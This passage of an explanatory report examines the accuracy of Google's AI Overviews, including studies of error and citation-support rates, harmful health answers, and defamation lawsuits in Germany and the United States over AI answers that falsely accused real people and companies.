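Google replied that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains mistakes and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Oumi answered that Gemini models score within about 3% of the same result on a version of the test that Google had corrected. That addresses only the mistakes. SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, as The Decoder pointed out, so 9% is probably higher than the error rate for everyday searches. The Decoder also noted that Oumi had not tested whether people would do better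 with ordinary search results.

Xu and colleagues used searches that were trending in the United States, which are closer to what people type, although about half were about sport. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare each one with the full text of the cited pages.

| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2025 and February 2026 | March and April 2026 |
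| Searches | 4,326 difficult factual questions | 55,393 trending searches, 7,583 with an overview |
| Compared with | Cited passages | Full cited pages |
| Correct answers | 85%, then 91% | Not measured |
| Claims with support | 67% | 89% |

Part of the gap in the last row comes from the method. If a page supported a claim outside the cited passage, Oumi counted the claim as unsupported and Xu and colleagues did not. In the larger study, 7.0% of claims appeared in none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted one of them, and 1.4% were claims on which the cited pages disagreed with each other. Some of these failures are not really Google's, because the researchers could not read cited social media posts and weather pages had often changed by the time they collected them. If the social media posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall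 from 11% to about 5%.

Both results are hard to reconcile with Reid's statement that overviews only show information backed by top results. In a billion queries, Oumi's 9% error rate would produce 90 million wrong answers, while the reported rate of one in 7 million would produce at most 143 policy violations. Even an error rate of one in a thousand would produce a million wrong answers.

The New York Times made the opposite mistake by multiplying the error rate by all of Google's 5 trillion searches a year, which gave "tens of millions" of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million, but this assumes that every search produces an overview. The Pew Research Center found overviews on 18% of searches in March 2025, which would bring the total down to about 9 million an hour. The total would be higher if overviews have since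 become more common, and lower if everyday questions are easier than Oumi's test questions.

In a test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026) reports a similar weakness.

### The health answers

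In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into AI Overviews on medical topics. One had listed a pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. The head of the cancer charity Eve Appeal called this "completely wrong information", according to Search Engine Journal. A representative of the mental health charity Mind said some answers about psychosis and eating disorders gave "very dangerous advice".

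Other overviews gave normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that they vary with age, sex and ethnicity. Google then removed the overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that neither search still produced one.

Google removed overviews for specific phrases, not for health searches as a whole, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded questions could still produce an overview. Reid had written in 2024 that Google doesn't simply fix queries "one by one", but it seems to have done so in this case.

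Health was nevertheless the best-supported subject in the study by Xu and colleagues, where the cited pages backed 94.8% of claims across only 74 health overviews. That figure measures support, not usefulness. A liver test range copied accurately from a good page can still mislead a patient whose normal range is different.

Google says its AI Overviews tell people when to seek expert advice, but Gregory reported in the Guardian that the company played these warnings down (*Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*).

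### How seldom people check the sources

Few readers click the links that let them check an overview. In July 2025, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reported on 68,879 searches by 900 American adults who agreed to share their browsing data. People clicked a link inside the overview in 1% of visits to results pages that had an overview. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

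Google dismissed Pew's study for its "flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. Pew could not prove that the overviews caused the difference in clicks, because the searches that produce them tend to be longer and are more often questions. A randomised experiment cited by Xu and colleagues avoided that problem and found that overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

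Reid had also written that clicks from overviews were "higher quality", meaning that people stayed longer on the page. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reported on an experiment that found no measurable difference in time on site or in how often people returned to their search.

### What the episode cost Google

The May 2024 answers caused Google some embarrassment and a few weeks of hurried repairs. The glue and rocks answers do not seem to have led to any fine or lawsuit, and nobody appears to have been harmed by following them. Regulators in the European Union and Britain have since examined AI Overviews, but mainly over the traffic that publishers lose.

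Google kept expanding the feature after the episode. Overviews were available in seven countries in 2024 and 229 countries and territories by 2025, according to Xu and colleagues. They had more than 2 billion monthly users by August 2026, according to Rijo's *Explaining AI Overviews* (2026). They also seem to have been good for business. Pichai told investors in July 2025 that overviews were bringing in over 10% more queries of the kinds that show them, as quoted in *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025).

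## Defamation cases over false AI answers, 2025 and 2026

AI answers have falsely linked real people and companies to fraud, murder and sexual assault. Some of them have sued for defamation, which is a false statement to others that harms the reputation of a person or company. Much depends on whether an AI answer counts as the AI company's own statement or a third party's. Search engines have long relied on a liability privilege, a legal rule that protects an online service from being held responsible for what third parties publish through it. That rule suits a list of links to other people's pages better than a paragraph written by Google's own software.

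### The Munich publishers

The most detailed ruling on this question so far is LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May 2026 from a regional court in Munich (case 26 O 869/26). The claimants were a publishing house, which has 12 imprints, and one of its subsidiaries. When people typed the publisher's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam".

On 20 January 2026, that search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices. It described subscription traps, demands for payment from customers who had already paid, and frequent changes of name and web address. A second overview, on 26 January, also described bills for services after phone calls that had never happened.

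Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about a different business and did not mention the publishers. The model had apparently applied that warning to the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers sent Google a formal demand by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February the search still produced a similar overview. On 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the hearing in April, the overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

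### Why the court called the overview Google's own statement

German law distinguishes between someone who causes an infringement directly and someone who only contributes to it. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that courts have put ordinary search engines in the second group, so they are liable only after someone notifies them of an obvious infringement. Google argued that it also belonged in the second group because its software merely displayed other people's information.

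The court disagreed. The overview summarised its sources in new words and under new headings, included advice on what to do about the supposed scam and, most importantly, contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court held that the statements were Google's because Google had introduced the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

Google relied on two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 that court ruled that search engines need not check pages before listing them, because people cannot use the internet without search engines and a search engine has no contact with the people who write the pages. The Munich judges replied that people can navigate the web with ordinary links and do not need an AI overview. They added that Google could check an overview without contacting anyone, by comparing it with its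 source pages.

The other decision, from 2013, concerned autocomplete. The Federal Court of Justice had held Google responsible in principle for the search terms it suggested, but generally only once it knew of a possible infringement. The Munich judges thought an overview went further than autocomplete because it answers a question rather than only suggesting one.

Google also argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a person remains liable for a false statement even if others could disprove it with more research. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which must be accurate for people who read no further. It added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links. Pew's finding that people rarely click the links inside an overview supports the court's comparison, although the judges did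 not rely on such data.

The court concluded that Google could not rely on the liability exemption for hosting services in the European Union's Digital Services Act, or on the narrower duties that German courts had developed for search engines.

Vetrugno concludes from the ruling that a company which puts a generative system before the public "now owns what that system says". The judges were a little more cautious. They thought it might be right to require Google to check a particular statement only after a complaint, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. They rejected Google's position that even after a complaint it had to act only on obvious infringements. That rule could have left the publishers with nobody to sue, because the people who wrote the linked pages had never made the false claims.

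### Free speech and the risk of repetition

The court then weighed the publishers' reputation against freedom of expression, which Google can invoke in Germany even as a foreign company. German law usually gives no right to spread false statements of fact, but it strongly protects opinions, even harsh or unreasonable ones.

The judges classed the sentence about dubious practices as an opinion, which helped Google, but they still prohibited it because it rested mainly on an alleged connection to other companies. The publishers had supplied a sworn statement that no such connection existed. The judges also gave the opinion less weight because an algorithm had generated it. They regarded it mainly as part of Google's business, and only secondarily as an exercise of anyone's right to express a view.

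Google pointed to customer reviews that complained about the publishers' service. But Google had to show that the factual claims that damaged the publishers' reputation were true, and the court held that anonymous reviews did not show this.

Google's last argument was that the overviews had already changed. The court still saw a risk of repetition because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty for breaking it and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again. A model generates each overview anew, so a false claim that has disappeared may return, which is less likely with a deleted article.

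### What the court ordered

The publishers won an interim injunction, a provisional order that prohibits Google from repeating eight claims about the parent company and seven about the subsidiary. Each future breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000, or detention of Google's managers for up to six months. Google paid no fine for the original overviews, and the publishers neither sought nor received damages.

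The court refused two parts of the application. The first concerned a claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt-collection company. The judges did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not disproved it. The second concerned a claim that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts dishonestly. Neither overview contained this claim; at most, readers might have inferred it. Because of these refusals, Google had to pay only 80% of the court costs and each publisher 10%.

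Google replied that it invests heavily in the quality of overviews and that "the vast majority" of answers are accurate, according to Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. The company announced an appeal in June, so the ruling was not final, and no appeal decision seems to have appeared since. Google's claim about accuracy would not have helped it in court, because a company falsely accused of fraud in one overview gains nothing from the accuracy of the others.

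### The Berlin ruling and the gap it leaves

Four days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google in another case about AI Overviews (52 O 62/26). A perfume company objected to overviews that named its perfumes, recommended cheaper imitations called "scent twins", and linked to their sellers. The company argued that Google was using its trademarks to promote the imitations.

SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, explains that trademark law covers only someone who uses a mark to sell or promote their own goods or services, and Google does not sell perfume. The Berlin judges also found that the overviews reflected the ordinary search results, linked to a source for each statement and did not steer users toward particular sellers, so a reasonable user would see them as a search format, not as Google's advertising.

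SKW Schwarz concludes that an overview becomes riskier for its provider the further it departs from its sources. That is sensible advice, but the two cases do not establish it as a rule, because the courts applied different laws. Neither ruling settles whether a provider is liable when an overview accurately paraphrases a defamatory page. The Munich judges leaned toward holding Google liable in that situation too. Some of the claims they prohibited may have come from customer reviews, and they held that Google had made those claims its own by rewording them.

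Other German courts have moved in the same direction as the Munich court. Vetrugno lists a Frankfurt ruling that accepted liability for overviews in principle under competition law, a Hamburg ruling on a claim that a chatbot fabricated, and a Hamm ruling under unfair-competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may give Germany its first binding answer.

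### Walters v. OpenAI and the disclaimer defence

American courts have focused on whether readers would believe an AI answer and whether the company was at fault. A private person generally has to show that the defendant was negligent. A public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

In 2023 the journalist Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters sued OpenAI. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for the company, the ABA Journal reported.

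Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) gives three grounds for the judge's decision: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have understood the answer as defamatory, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had no claim to damages.

The first ground relied heavily on disclaimers, which tell users that an AI answer may be wrong. An article from the think tank AEI quotes Cason's finding that Riehl had received "repeated disclaimers". Riehl also had much more specific reasons to doubt the answer. ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link to the complaint and had no information from the period when it was filed. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Riehl was also on the foundation's board and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

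The ruling therefore does not show that a standard warning protects a company when readers have no other reason to doubt an answer. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows these cases, argues that a statement can be defamatory even when readers know it carries a considerable risk of error. In a post listed in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, he quotes a warning that false answers can become more dangerous as models improve, because users learn to trust the models. If users stop taking disclaimers seriously, the disclaimers do little to protect people who are falsely accused.

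### Keene v. Google

Google has tried to extend the disclaimer defence to AI Overviews. James Keene is an author whose work for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025 overviews described him as serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia", and later as the murderer of three women. According to his complaint, the Wikipedia article did not contain the claim. In the series, Keene befriends a suspected serial killer in prison, so the model may have confused the two men.

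In January 2026 Google told the federal court in Illinois that ordinary users would not think its AI overviews conveyed facts, because they came with disclaimers (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). The argument is awkward for Google, which promotes overviews as a way to get answers quickly. The Munich court later made much the same point about their usefulness.

Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all, a question of fact he could not settle at that stage. He has therefore not decided whether a disclaimer would defeat the claim.

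Keene's amended complaint, filed on 14 October, alleges that Google privately apologised to him in 2025 and that its overviews still contained false statements about him in late September 2026, including that he was once a drug "kingpin". The court treats him as a limited public figure, so he must prove actual malice. He hopes to do this by showing that Google did not correct the errors after he complained. The amount he wants is unclear, because he asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page but appears to ask for $250 million in a later passage.

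### Wolf River Electric's lost contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has better evidence of harm than Walters had. It sued Google in March 2025 over overviews that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. PPC Land reported that Google had cited several sources, including a press release about real cases against other solar companies, but that none of the sources mentioned Wolf River. As in the Munich case, autocomplete made matters worse by suggesting that users add "lawsuit" to the company's name.

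Customers believed the overviews. One cancelled a $150,000 contract, and a non-profit withdrew from projects worth about $174,000. Wolf River is apparently not a public figure, so it would have to prove only negligence, which is easier than meeting the actual malice standard that Walters's and Keene's lawyers faced. Some answers had a disclaimer, but users had to click "Show more" to see it, and it said only that generative AI was experimental and that they should consult a professional for legal advice.

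The amount is more doubtful. Wolf River claims it lost $25 million in sales in 2024 and is seeking more than $110 million in damages. Its documented cancelled contracts total about $388,000, or 1.6% of the claimed loss. Other customers may have stayed away without giving a reason, but the company will have to persuade a court that false overviews were the cause.

Google said it had "acted quickly to fix" the problem, but PPC Land reported that a search in November 2025 still produced the false claim.

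The courts seem so far to have ruled only on where to hear the case, not on Google's liability. Google moved it to federal court in June 2025, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan held in January 2026 that the company had acted too late, as Reason (2026) reported. Google had already learned that the case qualified for federal court from a letter claiming more than $24 million in damages, according to Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026). The case went back to Minnesota state court.

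### Starbuck v. Google

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements from its AI tools. They included false claims that he had faced accusations of rape, had a criminal record and had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case.

A motion to dismiss comes before the parties exchange evidence. The judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a valid claim. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, described Delaware's test as whether success is possible, not whether it is probable. She therefore did not find that Google defamed anyone, and she wrote that she was taking no position on whether the claims were viable.

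The low standard mattered because some of Starbuck's allegations are weak. He alleges that Google's AI admitted to giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Google reasonably objected that Starbuck could not claim its AI habitually fabricates information and then rely on its statements. A language model does not normally have access to records of other users' conversations, and both admissions may well be hallucinations. Adams accepted them only because she could not rule them out before any evidence was available.

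Starbuck's complaints to Google are stronger evidence. He had publicly reported false statements by Bard in December 2023, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came after those letters. If the letters identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible, they could help prove actual malice. Starbuck did not attach the letters to his court complaint, so the judge did not know their contents.

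Google relied on the Walters ruling and on its own disclaimers. Adams replied that the Georgia judge had decided Walters after seeing evidence of which warnings Riehl had received. Starbuck's complaint did not mention a disclaimer, so Adams left the question of disclaimers for later. She added that Delaware law, unlike the test Google drew from Walters, does not require proof that a reader actually believed the statement.

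Claims Journal reported that the ruling concerned Bard, but all 22 statements at issue date from August to October 2025, well over a year after Google renamed it Gemini. Bard's earlier errors are only part of the background.

### Cases that end without a ruling

Starbuck had already settled a similar case against Meta in August 2025, and Meta took him on as an adviser. Nina Brown, a media law professor at Syracuse University, said she expected companies to settle whenever they were vulnerable, according to PPC Land. If she is right, the strongest claims may never reach a judgment, and published rulings will make AI companies look safer from liability than they are.

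The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has dropped the defamation suit he filed against Google in an Ontario court earlier in 2026. He had alleged that an AI summary falsely described him as a convicted sex offender (The Canadian Press, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit*, 2026). The court will not decide the case, and the withdrawal by itself does not show that his claim was weak.

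### Has anyone tested Section 230?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, the main American protection from liability for online services, prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It protects Google, for example, when a search result links to a defamatory blog post. It is much less clear whether it covers a sentence that Google's own model has written.

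Law professors Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI companies from liability for their models' answers. The defamation rulings have not tested this. Judge Cason decided for OpenAI on other grounds, and Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck. Google instead argued about damages, publication and malice, and accepted for the purposes of the motion that an AI answer can be defamatory.

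The closest ruling comes from Bouck, an advertising case. The court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). The reasoning resembles the Munich court's, but this ruling was also on a motion to dismiss, and it does not bind other courts.

Google would have a better argument under Section 230 if an overview closely repeated a defamatory web page. Its argument in Wolf River's case would be much weaker if none of the cited pages mentioned the company. American courts may soon have to consider intermediate cases. Volokh counted two more lawsuits, the eighth and ninth of their kind in the United States, in which the plaintiffs complain that an AI system mischaracterised real events rather than simply inventing them.
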